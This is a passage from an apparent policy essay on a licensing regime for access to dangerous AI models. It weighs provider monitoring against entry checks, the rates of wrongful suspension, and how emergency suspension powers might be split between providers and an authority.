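Suppose monitoring by providers catches half of the eight dangerous licensees before they cause serious harm, and wrongly suspends 0.1% of legitimate licensees each year. Four dangerous licensees remain, and about 200 legitimate licensees are wrongly suspended in the first year. Stricter entry checks in the earlier example achieved the same reduction but refused 8,000 more people. Monitoring looks far better on these assumptions, though nobody has measured either its catch rate or its wrongful suspension rate for AI users.

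Monitoring also has weaknesses that entry checks do not have. A fast attack may finish before anyone reads the alert, and an attacker can split the work among five providers so that none sees enough to be suspicious.

Strong privacy makes that last trick easier, because it stops providers from matching their records of any user, whether Dana or an attacker. One compromise is to give each licensee a different pseudonym at each provider and let only the authority connect the pseudonyms. The authority would do this after a serious alert, under a written rule, and ask the other providers about that person alone.

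Not every alert justifies a suspension. Wybitul suggests that a provider could answer borderline requests but log them more closely and review them. A reviewer might ask for the client's signed statement while Dana continues to work.

### Who may suspend a licensee

Neutrality depends heavily on what happens after an alert. If Anthropic could suspend anyone on suspicion for as long as it liked, it would regain the discretion the licence had taken away. Even acting in good faith, it might be as overcautious as the drug wholesalers.

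The effect would be worse if one provider could suspend a licence everywhere on suspicion. If every licensee used all five providers and each provider independently made mistakes at the 0.1% rate, the number of legitimate users suspended each year would rise from about 200 to nearly 1,000. A provider with a grudge could also cut off a competitor's staff from every other provider's models.

Some abuse would show up in the statistics. If 500 licensees worked for Anthropic's competitors, about one of them would be wrongly suspended every two years at the ordinary rate, so ten wrongful suspensions in one year would be hard to explain by chance. But if a start-up had two licensed testers and both were suspended in the week before it launched a product, statistics could not be used to determine whether the cause was malice or bad luck, so someone independent has to examine each case.

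The law could therefore divide emergency powers as follows.

| Emergency | What the provider may do | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected misuse by one licensee | Stop the work at once and suspend its own service for up to 72 hours, sending the evidence to the authority the same day | End or extend that suspension, and suspend the licence at all providers if the evidence justifies it |
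| Stolen key | Block it immediately | Add it to the revocation list and replace it once the licensee proves her identity |
| Newly discovered flaw in a model's safeguards | Withdraw the model from all licensees | Order the withdrawal for up to 14 days, with written reasons and prompt court review |
| Fault in the revocation list | Use the last valid copy for up to one hour | Restore the list and tell providers which recent changes they missed |

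In the third case, the provider must withdraw the model from every licensee. If it could exempt favoured customers, it could use a safety problem to choose which licensees keep access. The provider could still let its engineers use the model to repair the flaw.

Dana would receive the reasons for a suspension unless disclosing them would expose another investigation, in which case an independent reviewer would see them. If the authority cleared her, the provider would have to restore her access and could not suspend her again on the same evidence. A provider that suspended her without reasonable grounds would have to compensate her, which would give it a reason to check carefully before suspending anyone.

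After 72 hours, the provider's suspension would end unless the authority extended it. Without this limit, a provider could keep a rival out just because officials were slow. The limit could also let an attacker return if the authority had a backlog. In this example, however, monitoring produces about 200 mistaken suspensions and four correct ones in the first year, or roughly four cases a week, which a small team on call every day could decide in time.
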